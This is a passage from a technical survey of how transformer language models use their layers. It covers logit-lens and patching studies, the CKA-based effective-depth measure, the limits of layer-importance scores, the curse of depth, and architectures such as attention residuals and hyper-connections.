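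They first applied the logit lens at the last token of pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, the lens began to give family words a high probability about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most smaller models, accuracy started to rise at the same layer for every story length and remained poor. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B and the 7B models of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, accuracy started to rise several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones.

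This is the most direct sign of adaptive depth use in ordinary pretrained models, but differences in final accuracy could explain part of it. Suppose accuracy rises steadily between layers 20 and 28, from 0 to 80 per cent on short stories and from 0 to 20 per cent on long ones. Accuracy then reaches 10 per cent at layer 21 on short stories and at layer 24 on long ones, although both curves start and end at the same layers. Comparing only stories that the model solves would remove this effect.

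Results from Phi-4-Reasoning also show why the final output can be misleading. On ten-hop stories, its accuracy under the lens reached up to 50 per cent in the middle layers, then dropped to 10 per cent at the last layer, where its top token was often a blank line of the kind used in fill-in exercises. Curth and colleagues think this is partly because later training tuned the model for a chat format, which they didn't use. The last layers seem to have replaced a correct answer with a token that suited the expected format. Measures that compare each layer with the final prediction would count such an answer as unsettled until the end, even though the relation was readable many layers earlier.

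### Tracing one relation through the layers

The second method in the family-story study is causal patching. Curth and colleagues start with a story that contains only brothers and sisters, so the answer is also "brother" or "sister". They then change one relation so that the answer becomes "uncle" or "aunt". While the model reads the altered story, they replace the stream at one position and one layer with the stream from the original story, and check how far the original prediction returns.

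To score this, let $\Delta$ be the logit of the original prediction minus the logit of the new one. The recovery score is

$$\mathrm{Rec} = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}}-\Delta_{\text{altered}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}}-\Delta_{\text{altered}}}\right\}.$$

If "brother" leads "uncle" by 3 in the original run and trails it by 3 in the altered run, and patching makes them equal, the score is (0 + 3)/(3 + 3), or 0.5. A score of 1 means the patch fully restores the original preference.

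The score is high at the changed word until later positions pick up the altered relation, and it becomes high at the last token once the relation reaches it. In the layers between, both scores are low and the information is spread over other positions.

In most pretrained models, the score at the changed word fell at earlier layers when the story was longer, so the model began to pass the relation on sooner. The score at the last token also began to rise earlier. Curth and colleagues read this as greater use of depth to combine information across tokens. But a process that both starts and finishes earlier may have shifted to earlier layers without using more of them. In stories with more varied relations, the process started earlier but did not finish earlier, so the evidence that it covers a wider range of layers is stronger there.

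Story length may also contribute. A longer story has more words after the changed one, and each can hold a copy of the altered relation that the patch doesn't reach. The score at the changed word could then fall earlier even if the model's computation were no harder. The experiments used about 30 stories per setting and included wrong predictions, as long as changing the relation changed the prediction.

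### What finetuning changes

Finetuning made the pattern clearer. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, scoring only the answer token. They either trained all the weights or used LoRA, which trains only small matrices, here added to the attention sublayers. All the models learned to solve new stories of the lengths they had trained on.

| | LoRA on attention | Full finetuning |
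|---|---|---|
| Layer at which the answer becomes readable | About the same for all lengths | Later for longer stories, especially in larger models |
| Layers that combine information across tokens | More for longer stories | More for longer stories, and more overall |
| Accuracy on stories of 11 to 15 hops | Holds up | Falls |
| Perplexity of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia text (15.6 before) | 15.7 | Over 1,000 |

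Under both regimes, longer stories made the models start combining relations earlier and finish later. The depth score might not reflect this wider range of layers at all, because the centre of the range could stay in the same place.

The fully finetuned models give the strongest evidence of adaptive depth use, but they had lost their general ability to predict text. Curth and colleagues suggest that an ordinary model needs many of its layers for other work, such as joining tokens into words, which leaves fewer for a hard problem. They also suggest that full finetuning generalised worse because a model that already uses every layer for ten-hop stories has no more to use for longer ones.

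Csordás and colleagues found a weaker effect when they finetuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic. After finetuning, skipping later layers had a larger effect, but only through the last one or two tokens before the answer, and residual erasure showed no clear change. They therefore regard the effect as superficial. However, the family-story study also applied its lens at the last token before the answer, which is a natural place for a model to finish a calculation. The two groups may partly disagree about which positions should count. When Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on arithmetic, the models did use later layers for later steps, so the transformer design doesn't rule this out.

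### Why the studies disagree

Averaging over an answer's tokens can hide a large change in a few of them. Suppose that 95 of an answer's 100 tokens settle at layer 30 on any problem, and that the other five settle at layer 40 on an easy problem and at layer 50 on a hard one. The average is then 30.5 for the easy problem and 31 for the hard one. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) showed that answers from OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B do contain such a mixture. Words like "and" often settled early, while results after an equals sign settled late.

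A model can also handle a harder problem by writing more text instead of using more layers. Chen and colleagues counted the share of tokens that settle only in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers. When they set GPT-OSS-120B to a higher reasoning level, which changes the instructions but not the weights, it solved more problems but this share fell. They suggest that the model trades depth per token for length. If so, we should expect flat results on GSM8K and AIME, since a worked solution can divide a hard problem into steps that are each about as easy as those of a simple one, which a one-token answer cannot do.

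Difficulty levels don't directly measure the number of serial steps a problem needs. A competition problem may be hard because it needs an unusual idea, even if the calculation that follows is short. The number of hops is a better measure but still imperfect. Adding a brother or sister to a family chain usually leaves the answer unchanged, so a ten-hop story may need far fewer than ten operations. A model can also combine several relations in parallel, as with the star-shaped graphs, so ten relations need only four rounds. In four-hop questions from MQuAKE, the final answer can become readable before the first intermediate entity does, so more hops don't necessarily mean a longer sequence of steps.

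Reporting depth as a fraction of a model's layers can make a real difference look small. If one extra hop takes three layers, it raises the ratio by 0.11 in a 28-layer model but by only 0.05 in a 64-layer one. Counting layers is therefore clearer for comparing problems within one model. Ratios are still useful for comparing models of different sizes. In Hu and colleagues' results, the ratio stays roughly constant while the number of layers more than doubles, which suggests that the settling point depends more on the model's depth than on how many steps the problem takes.

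Finally, a model that can't solve a harder problem may not have a longer procedure to run on it. The counts in Liu and colleagues' *Layer-Order Inversion* imply that Llama 3 8B had all the facts and combined them correctly in at most a third of MQuAKE's four-hop questions. A random sample of 20 might contain six or seven successes, so an average over all 20 would mostly reflect failures. Larger models should do better, but any test that doesn't separate successes from failures still has this problem. Poor accuracy could also explain why the smaller pretrained models in the family-story study showed no difference between short and long stories.

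Differences in the tasks don't explain everything. When Curth and colleagues applied the measures of update size and direction to their own pretrained models, story length had no consistent effect, even though the same stories had produced differences under the lens. But in finetuned models, the direction measure changed clearly with the number of hops. Coarse measures like these can apparently miss a weak effect even if they detect a strong one.

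### A test that both sides could accept

Both sides could agree on prompts that differ only in the number of dependent steps. Each prompt would list the same number of invented links between names, in random order, and ask which name is one, two, three or more links from a given start. Prompt length and the set of possible answers would then stay the same as the number of steps increased. Every answer would be a single token, and each prompt would include several chains of equal length so that the model could not guess the answer from the end of a list.

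A comparison of shorter and longer chains should include only prompts that the model answers correctly and on which changing any link changes its answer. The groups should also match in the model's final confidence, because a less confident answer crosses a fixed threshold at a later layer. Researchers could then replace the model's internal representation of each intermediate name and record the last layer at which the replacement still changes the answer. If the model uses depth adaptively, this layer should be later for names further along the chain, and the final answer should form later when there are more links. If it uses a fixed procedure, longer chains should finish at the same layer as shorter ones.

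Searching for the smallest set of layers that gives a correct answer would be a poor substitute for measuring how many layers a model uses, because the model may use more layers than it needs. The search can also find paths that are right by chance. In *Skip a Layer or Loop it?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2025) searched for ways to skip and repeat layers on each question, using the correct answer to guide the search. They found a shorter working path for more than 75 per cent of the questions that the models already answered correctly. But on an easy multiple-choice science test, six models with original scores from 24.8 to 76.0 per cent all reached exactly 95.8 per cent after the search. Some of these paths may have been lucky, since twenty random guesses among four options include the right one 99.7 per cent of the time.

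The test should also be run on a model in which harder problems are already known to need more layers. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on questions with two to four hops and found that the number of layers needed grew linearly with the number of hops. If a measure can't distinguish two hops from four in such a model, it can't show that depth use is fixed in a larger one. If each hop took three layers in a 64-layer model, going from two hops to four would delay the answer by six layers. This is twice the largest difference between tasks in Qwen2.5-32B, so a measurement at the answer token should be able to detect it.

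## What measures of effective depth show

Researchers can also check a measure of depth on artificial data whose structure they know, as Gahtan and colleagues did with $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$, their count of distinguishable states. They also calculated the value of $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ when every layer writes something unrelated to what the others write. That value is below 2 however many layers a model has, so a $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ near 2 doesn't mean that a model uses only two layers.

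### Comparing layers across many texts

The data were 10,000 passages of educational web text, each up to 512 tokens long. After every layer, Gahtan and colleagues averaged the residual stream over the tokens of each passage. Each layer $l$ then has a table $H_l$ with one row per passage and one column per coordinate of the stream, and they subtracted each column's average. To compare two layers they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing the layers of neural networks:

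$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_l,H_m)=\frac{\|H_m^{\top}H_l\|_F^2}{\|H_l^{\top}H_l\|_F\,\|H_m^{\top}H_m\|_F}.$$

Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is 1 if both layers arrange the passages in the same way relative to one another, and 0 if the differences between passages at one layer have no linear relation to those at the other. Rotating or enlarging the whole arrangement does not change the score. For example, if one layer separates English passages from French ones along one direction, another layer separates them along a perpendicular direction, and nothing else varies, their CKA is 1.

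$D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ averages similarity scores computed with CKA. For 32 artificial states constructed to be unrelated in the sample itself, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ was 31.9, close to its maximum of 32. For 32 tables of independent random numbers, it was only 8.3, because two such tables still had a CKA of 0.093. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA gives inflated similarity scores to random tables with many columns relative to their rows, and that a corrected version does not. In seven language models, the corrected version changed $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ by at most 0.002, so this bias doesn't explain their low values.

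### What unrelated updates would produce

Suppose that every layer's update varies across passages with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that the updates of different layers are uncorrelated. Leave the embedding aside. The state after layer $l$ is then a sum of $l$ updates and has covariance $l\Sigma$, and the state after a higher layer $m$ has covariance $m\Sigma$. The two states have the first $l$ updates in common, and the remaining updates are unrelated to these, so the covariance between the states is also $l\Sigma$. This gives

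$$\mathrm{CKA}(H_l,H_m)=\frac{\|l\Sigma\|_F^2}{\|l\Sigma\|_F\,\|m\Sigma\|_F}=\frac{l}{m}.$$

The states after layers 16 and 32 have a similarity of 0.5, even though each of the sixteen layers in between adds something new.

Layer $m$ has similarities of $1/m$, $2/m$ and so on up to $(m-1)/m$ with the layers below it, which add up to $(m-1)/2$. Counting each pair in both orders and adding the layer's match with itself gives $m$. The sum over all layers is therefore $L(L+1)/2$, and

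$$D_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{L^2}{L(L+1)/2}=\frac{2L}{L+1}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is 1.94 for 32 layers and 1.97 for 64, so the ratio $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ nearly halves when the number of layers doubles, even though every layer does unrelated work. For models with at least 7 billion parameters, the measured ratio is between 2 and 5 per cent. Residual connections produce about the same ratio by themselves, so a low ratio does not by itself show that layers are wasted.

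The reference value assumes that all layers write in the same set of directions, independently of one another. It is not a ceiling, and other reference values are also reasonable. If each layer instead writes only in its own directions, perpendicular to those of every other layer, the same calculation gives a similarity of $\sqrt{l/m}$, and $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ for 32 layers falls to 1.46. The layers' updates are unrelated in this case too, so a measured value between 1.46 and 1.94 is not enough to show that a 32-layer model's updates are correlated.

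### Sixteen trained models

The table gives the measured values, with the last column showing how far they fall below $2L/(L+1)$.

| Models | Layers | $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ | Below the reference by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 1.4B (five models) | 6–24 | 1.23–1.46 | 23–28% |
| OLMo-2, 1B to 13B (three models) | 16–40 | 1.12–1.18 | 40–41% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8B to 27B (five models) | 24–64 | 1.08–1.34 | 32–44% |
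| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1.47 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | 1.54 | 21% |
| Gemma-3-12b | 48 | 2.30 | −18% (above it) |

Fifteen of the sixteen models are below the reference. But Llama and Mistral are close to 1.46, the value that uncorrelated updates in separate directions would give, so we need direct evidence about the updates.

Gahtan and colleagues applied CKA to the updates themselves. In six models, the average similarity between neighbouring layers' updates was 0.60 to 0.85. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.81, whereas random vectors of the same width would score about 0.29 with this many passages, so the updates of neighbouring layers evidently have much in common.

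Other reference values keep more of each model's own properties. For Llama, giving the uncorrelated updates their measured sizes raises the reference from 1.94 to about 2.5, so unequal sizes can't explain why the measured value is low. Including the embedding makes no difference. Adding the measured similarities between updates lowers the reference to about 1.06, which is below the measured value. In all sixteen models, the measured value is lower than the references without correlation and higher than the one with it.

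Correlated updates are therefore the best explanation of the gap, but the last reference is only a rough guide to Llama's measured value. It is too low by 0.42, while the original reference is too high by 0.46. One possible reason is that CKA ignores signs. It gives the same score to an update that erases what the previous layer wrote as to one that repeats it, although erasing and repeating affect the later states very differently.

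Untrained copies of the models have $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ values in the same low range as the trained models. With random weights, $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is about 1.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, which is lower than after training, and about 1.5 for the 2B Qwen3.5 model, which is higher. These values can't reflect how well a network uses its depth, because an untrained network has learned nothing. So neither a low $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ nor a gap below the reference is evidence that training left layers unused.

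### Long first tokens and training checkpoints

Gemma's exceptional value seems to come from averaging over tokens. At layer 7, the vector of its first token is 11 times as long as those of other tokens, so it can dominate a passage's average. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token's vector to the same length before averaging, Gemma came out 34 per cent below the reference instead of above it. Removing the direction along which the passages' vectors vary most put it 31 per cent below. Using only the second token put it 42 per cent below in one analysis and 35 per cent in another. CKA is generally sensitive to extreme values. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how moving a single data point can reduce the CKA of two identical representations almost to zero.

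Scaling the tokens also removes most of the differences between families. After scaling, all sixteen models are 30 to 45 per cent below the reference, and Llama and Mistral, at 41 and 42 per cent, are level with OLMo-2. Much of the original difference apparently comes from a few very long vectors. Gahtan and colleagues take the original differences as a sign that design and training choices shape each family's stream, and these choices may well matter too.

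The same vectors may affect how the gap changes during training. In OLMo-2, the gap hardly changes. The 1B model is about 40 per cent below the reference at the first measured checkpoint, after 21 billion tokens, and the 13B model stays 40 to 43 per cent below from initialisation to 5 trillion tokens. In Pythia-1.4B, the gap shrinks from 44 per cent after 2 billion tokens to 26 per cent after 300 billion. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that Pythia models develop their long first-token vectors about 1,000 steps into training, or after about 2 billion tokens. With scaled tokens, the finished Pythia-1.4B is 42 per cent below the reference, close to the 44 per cent gap after 2 billion tokens.

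A higher $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ isn't necessarily better. In a 12-layer model that learned to predict Shakespeare's text letter by letter, Gahtan and colleagues multiplied the stream by a fixed factor below 1 before each sublayer added its output. A factor of 0.75 left $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ about the same. A factor of 0.25 raised it from 1.1 to 3.2, but the model then did no better than guessing from letter frequencies.

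### What the authors claim for the measure

Gahtan and colleagues describe $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ as a summary of how similar a model's accumulated states are, and they say this doesn't mean that deeper layers don't compute. Their claims cover only models that generate text from left to right, measured on one collection of web text. They also note that CKA can't detect a layer that only rotates the stream. To learn which design choices cause the differences between families, researchers would need to train models that differ in one choice at a time.

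They say that $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ isn't meant for choosing which layers to prune, and it did poorly when they tested it for that. They scored each layer of Llama 3.1 8B by how much its removal changed $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$. Perplexity rose from 4.6 to 34,625 when they skipped the four layers this score ranked as safest to remove, but only to 10.0 when they skipped the four with the lowest Block Influence, a score that compares the stream's direction before and after a layer.

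$D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ does not measure ability either. Among the five Qwen3.5 models, those with a lower $D_{\mathrm{eff}}/L$ scored higher on MMLU, with a correlation of −0.90. But larger models in this family tend to have more layers, and the ratio falls with the number of layers almost by definition.

CKA is also a poor way to look for a short calculation inside a large model. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) found that CKA failed an intuitive test of sensitivity to principal components, the perpendicular directions along which states vary most. Suppose one direction accounts for 99 per cent of the variance across texts, and a second direction accounts for the remaining 1 per cent and holds an intermediate result. Deleting the second direction lowers CKA only from 1 to 0.99995. Averaging states over a passage makes such a result even harder to find, because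 a sum or a name used at one position is only one part in several hundred of the average.

### Perpendicular at each token, correlated across texts

Liu and colleagues found that neighbouring updates are nearly perpendicular. This finding and a CKA of 0.6 to 0.85 can both be correct because they come from different measurements. Liu and colleagues looked at many angles, each between two updates at a single token, whereas CKA compares how two layers' updates vary from text to text.

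CKA ignores the directions in which layers write. If two layers each mark whether a token is English or French, their updates can be perpendicular at every token and still have a CKA of 1.

The second is the averaging over tokens. Suppose 5 per cent of the squared length of each update comes from a component that both layers share and that stays constant throughout a passage, while the rest is independent across tokens and layers. At a single token, the cosine between the two updates is about 0.05, an angle of 87 degrees. Averaging over 500 tokens divides the squared length of the independent part by 500 but leaves the shared part unchanged, so the cosine between the averages is about 0.96. Topic, language and style are plausible examples of such a component, because they vary more between passages than within them.

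The angles and the similarities across texts therefore measure different things. The angles are evidence about whether the stream keeps moving in one direction, although Liu and colleagues note that they had no calibrated reference for language models. The similarities are evidence that layers respond to many of the same differences between passages.

Neither measurement shows whether the layers work in parallel. If one layer writes a number and the next layer writes five times that number, their updates have a CKA of 1 across prompts, even though the second update depends on the first. Two layers that each read the topic from the embedding could have the same CKA without either depending on the other. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to intervene on the first layer and see whether the second layer's update changes.

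### What each kind of measure can miss

The other measures of depth have blind spots of their own.

| Measure | Sense of effective depth | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| $D_{\mathrm{eff}}$ from CKA between states | Distinct states | Small or local results; low values in any residual network |
| Update size or Block Influence | Removal, by proxy | Small updates that later layers amplify |
| Sign of the cosine | Settling, by proxy | Features that share directions |
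| Logit lens | Settling | Information that the output step can't read |
| Skipping, effect on the output | Removal | Damage from unfamiliar states |
| Skipping, largest effect on later updates | Serial chain | Unfamiliar states; one unusual token can set the value |

A small update can be essential if later layers amplify it. Suppose the stream has length 10 and a layer adds a perpendicular update of length 0.1. The layer's Block Influence is only 0.00005, but a later layer can multiply that component by a hundred, making it as long as the original stream. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) prove that for any set of distinct labelled texts, there is a transformer that classifies all of them correctly but misclassifies all of them when the layer with the lowest score of this kind is removed. That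 score can be arbitrarily close to zero. Their construction needs later layers that amplify the small change, and other layers that make large changes in directions irrelevant to the answer.

A constructed transformer shows only what is possible, so Hinostroza and colleagues also tested trained ones. Layer 16 of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo-2, changes the direction of the stream very little, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66 per cent on average over ten datasets. Across the 28 middle layers, the correlation between the score and the effect of removal was moderate in Pythia (0.46), weak in Mistral (0.23) and very weak in OLMo (0.15). The score gave a layer the wrong rank in 93.8 per cent of cases, but many of these errors were small, and a random ranking of 28 layers would be wrong 96.4 per cent of the time. By Hinostroza and colleagues' stricter count, 53.6 per cent of the rankings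 were substantially wrong.

One proposal is to measure directly how much accuracy a model loses when a layer is removed. The loss varies by task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41 per cent on a set of maths problems but by about 1 per cent on a set of programming tasks. A single score per layer, averaged over general text, can't represent this difference.

The sign of the cosine between a layer's update and the stream can be misleading when features are not orthogonal. Suppose feature A points along (1, 0), feature B points along (−0.6, 0.8), and the stream contains three units of A and one of B, so the stream is (2.4, 0.8). A layer that adds another unit of B strengthens a feature that is already there, but the cosine between its update and the stream is −0.32, which Csordás and colleagues would interpret as erasing.

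The logit lens can make a prediction appear to form later than it does. Liu and colleagues used a variant that passes a middle layer's state through the model's own last layer before the output step. This may recover information that the plain lens misses, but the result also includes the last layer's computation. Even if a state were perfectly readable, researchers would still have to choose a threshold, and Hu and colleagues' criteria differed on that choice.

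Skipping a layer can do damage that has nothing to do with the calculation under study. Suppose a layer adds the same constant vector to the stream on every input, and later layers have learned to expect it. The vector carries no information about the prompt, but skipping the layer gives every later layer an input that it never met in training. Replacing the layer's update with its average over many texts would keep the constant and remove only what depends on the prompt. Csordás and colleagues used this kind of replacement when they erased single tokens, but not when they skipped layers. (Self-repair causes the opposite error.)

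Csordás and colleagues take the largest effect over all tokens and prompts to catch rare computations, but this maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens, which makes results from samples of different sizes hard to compare. If an effect above 1 occurs on one token in a thousand, a sample of 100 tokens has a 10 per cent chance of including it, and a sample of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. Their maps also cap values at 1, so a pair of layers with an effect of 1 looks the same as a pair with an effect of 20. Reporting the median and a high percentile along with the maximum would show whether a bright cell reflects most tokens, a small group of hard ones or a single outlier.

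## Whether architecture or training makes late layers weak

The late layers of Llama 3.1 70B write small updates and depend little on one another. Most models that show this pattern have a pre-norm architecture and were trained to predict text, so either the architecture or the training could be the cause. To separate the two, researchers have trained new architectures on the same text and applied new training methods to the same architecture.

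### The curse of depth

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) attribute the weakness of late layers to architecture. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, they report that nearly half the layers in Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen models are less effective than expected, and they trace this to the growth of the residual stream.

Let $\sigma_{l-1}$ be the typical size of the stream's entries before layer $l$, so that $\sigma_{l-1}^2$ is the stream's variance. Let $F_l$ stand for everything the layer does after normalisation, so that $h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l(h_{l-1}/\sigma_{l-1})$. The derivative, which tells how a small change below the layer affects the stream above it, is

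$$\frac{\partial h_l}{\partial h_{l-1}} = I + \frac{1}{\sigma_{l-1}}\,F'_l\,P_{l-1}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the change on unaltered. $F'_l$ measures how strongly the layer responds to its normalised input, and $P_{l-1}$ drops any change along the direction of the stream, which normalisation removes. The layer receives only the stream's direction, and a change of fixed size turns a long vector less than a short one, so the second term includes the factor $1/\sigma_{l-1}$. If that term has size 0.5 when $\sigma_{l-1}$ is 1, it has size 0.01 when $\sigma_{l-1}$ is 50.

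A deep layer's derivative therefore approaches the identity as the residual stream grows, so its update hardly responds to what earlier layers added to the stream. The interaction terms in Dherin and Munn's expansion contain the derivative of that update, so they would shrink too, and late layers would in effect run in parallel. If the argument is right, it explains why skipping one late layer in Llama barely changes the updates of the others.

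The weak point of the variance argument is the rate of growth. Sun and colleagues hold that the variance grows exponentially with depth. Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, restate the theorem and list exponential growth among its assumptions, along with independent Gaussian inputs and weights. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives linear growth, because each layer adds about the same variance. Over 64 layers, linear growth in the variance makes the standard deviation $\sigma$ 8 times larger, which would weaken late layers. If the variance instead grows by 20 per cent per layer, $\sigma$ becomes more than 300 times larger, and late layers would be negligible.

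Exponential growth also fits badly with the claim that deep layers change little. The variance of the residual stream can rise by 20 per cent at every layer only if the updates grow in proportion to the stream. If they are perpendicular to it, each one is 0.45 times as long as the stream and turns it by 24 degrees. An update that large could be independent of the layer's input only if it were nearly the same for every prompt. Moreover, in Llama 3.1 70B the updates grow in proportion to the stream in the first half of the layers, as exponential growth requires, but more slowly than the stream in the second half, where the weak layers are.

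Muhtar and colleagues tested the argument by training pre-norm models of different depths at a controlled width. The variance after the last layer rose with depth, and the deeper models used their layers less effectively. This fits the theory, but it doesn't show that the growing variance made the models use their layers less effectively, and the deeper models also had more parameters.

### Scaling down the input of deep layers

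As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalised input of layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$:

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{l}}\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1})\right).$$

To see where the factor comes from, suppose that a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input and that updates are perpendicular. Layer $l$ then writes an update of length $u/\sqrt{l}$ instead of $u$, and the squared length of the stream after $n$ layers is

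$$u^2\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)\approx u^2(\ln n + 0.58).$$

After 64 layers this is $4.7u^2$, compared with $64u^2$ without the factor. Growth has almost stopped.

However, the next update, the 65th, is also shorter. Its length is $u/\sqrt{65}$, so its relative size is 0.06, about half the 0.125 it would have without scaling. In this idealised case, scaling makes late layers weaker at the start of training. It could still help if the stream would otherwise grow exponentially, or if it leads training to a better set of weights.

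The factor of $1/\sqrt{l}$ doesn't change what the finished model can compute. Normalisation usually includes a learned gain for each entry of the vector, and gains $\sqrt{l}$ times larger would cancel the factor. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) points out that a layer needs an output about as long as the stream to overwrite it, and suggests that trained models produce such outputs mainly by raising the gains, because weight decay limits the other weights.

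Sun and colleagues found in their own tests, on models from 130 million to 1 billion parameters, that LayerNorm Scaling improved pretraining and that the advantage persisted after finetuning. They attribute the gains to the deeper layers contributing more. The conference version of *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* extends the tests to 7 billion parameters.

Kapl and colleagues found no such change in depth use. They trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on 200 and 400 billion tokens. LayerNorm Scaling lowered the loss on held-out text from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger one. At both sizes, the scaled models had a lower depth score than ordinary ones and reached their best performance at an earlier layer, the opposite of the method's intended effect. The larger model's accuracy fell from 13.75 to 11.0 per cent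 on maths word problems but rose from 34.84 to 44.38 per cent on synthetic reasoning tasks. LayerNorm Scaling can therefore improve some results, but apparently not by making late layers do more.

### Trading width for layers

A deeper model usually has more parameters, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of depth. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept the parameter count at about 400 million and reduced the width as they added layers. Their widest model has 16 layers and a stream width of 1,216. The width falls to 896 with 32 layers and to 640 with 70. They trained every model from scratch on about 8 billion tokens of educational web text, with a learning rate tuned for each design.

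They compared ten designs:

| Group | Designs | Change from the pre-norm baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Pre-norm | None |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm Scaling, Sandwich-LN, DeepNorm, KEEL | Where and how strongly the model normalises |
| Several streams | Hyper-Connections (HC), mHC | Four residual streams instead of one |
| Access to earlier layers | Full AttnRes, Block AttnRes, MoDA | Layers read earlier outputs directly |

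When the pre-norm model went from 16 to 32 layers, its loss rose from 2.759 to 2.782 (perplexity from 15.8 to 16.2). The 32-layer model was narrower, so it needed fewer parameters for its embedding table and output step. It did worse even though this left a larger share of its parameters in the layers. This result alone doesn't show that the added layers contributed nothing, since every layer was also narrower. But all ten designs lose the same width, so a design that improves with depth must gain more from its extra layers than it loses from being narrower.

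None of the four normalisation designs improved steadily with depth. DeepNorm and KEEL normalise the stream itself after every addition, so it can't grow from layer to layer. If growth were the whole problem, these two designs should have benefited from more layers. This isn't a clean test, though, because both multiply the old stream before adding each new update, so the update still starts out small relative to the stream. In KEEL the multiplier equals the number of sublayers, which is 64 in a 32-layer model.

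Shiwei Liu co-wrote both *The Curse of Depth* and *DepthBench*, so the poor result for LayerNorm Scaling doesn't come from a rival group. Wang and colleagues found that this design works best at a learning rate five times the baseline's, so tests that use the same rate for every design may underestimate it.

### Two ways of carrying results upward

Only Full AttnRes and HC improved steadily with depth. Both change which earlier results a layer receives. In a pre-norm model, every earlier update reaches a layer with a weight of 1, so a result the layer needs arrives mixed with all the others.

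The Kimi Team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced attention residuals, or AttnRes, in 2026. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out, a layer's input is a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier outputs, with weights from a softmax:

$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(q_l\cdot\mathrm{Norm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

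Here $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $q_l$ is a vector that layer $l$ learns. In *DepthBench* each attention or MLP sublayer has its own $q$. If three earlier outputs have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first gets 79 per cent of the weight and the others about 11 per cent each. The outputs differ from token to token, so the weights do too. Since the scores use normalised outputs, an output doesn't get more weight just because it has a larger norm.

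Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, keep a single update per layer but give the model several parallel streams. With the streams as the columns of a matrix $H$, each sublayer computes

$$H_l = H_{l-1}A_l + F_l\big(\mathrm{Norm}(H_{l-1}\alpha_l)\big)\,\beta_l^{\top}.$$

The weights $\alpha_l$ determine how much the sublayer reads from each stream, $\beta_l$ how much it writes to each, and $A_l$ how the streams mix. The model learns these weights and can adjust them to the input. Suppose two streams never mix. Layer 5 writes only to the second, layers 6 to 29 write only to the first, and layer 30 reads only from the second. Layer 30 then receives layer 5's result without the 24 updates in between.

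More generally, the output of sublayer $i$ reaches sublayer $l$ with weight

$$w_{i\to l} = \beta_i^{\top}A_{i+1}\cdots A_{l-1}\alpha_l.$$

In the trained HC models these weights are largest between nearby layers but remain substantial over longer distances.

The table compares the two designs with pre-norm. The last two columns describe 32-layer models and exclude the effects of the first quarter of the layers, which matter in almost every design.

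| Design | Loss, 16 layers | Loss, 32 layers | Layer pairs with a strong effect when the lower one is skipped | Layer pairs whose swap changes the loss by over 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | 2.759 | 2.782 | About 1% | About 8% |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | About 16% | About 46% |
| HC | 2.729 | 2.699 | About 7% | About 35% |

Full AttnRes is 0.008 better than pre-norm at 16 layers and 0.064 better at 32, so almost all its advantage appears as depth increases. HC is 0.030 better at 16 layers, so part of its gain doesn't depend on the added depth. Both designs kept improving up to 70 layers. They also improved with depth when Wang and colleagues held the number of parameters in the layers at about 300 million and let the model's total parameter count fall. Each design adds at most 0.3 million parameters to a 24-layer model.

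Direct access to earlier layers isn't enough by itself to make a model improve steadily with depth. MoDA didn't, even though it lets each attention sublayer also use keys and values from lower layers and adds 48 million parameters.

The comparison holds parameters and training text equal, but not computation. Going from 16 to 70 layers increases the computation needed to read a 4,096-token prompt from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations and more than doubles the memory needed for attention. Running time grows even faster, because narrow layers use the hardware less efficiently.

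### Lower loss and longer chains

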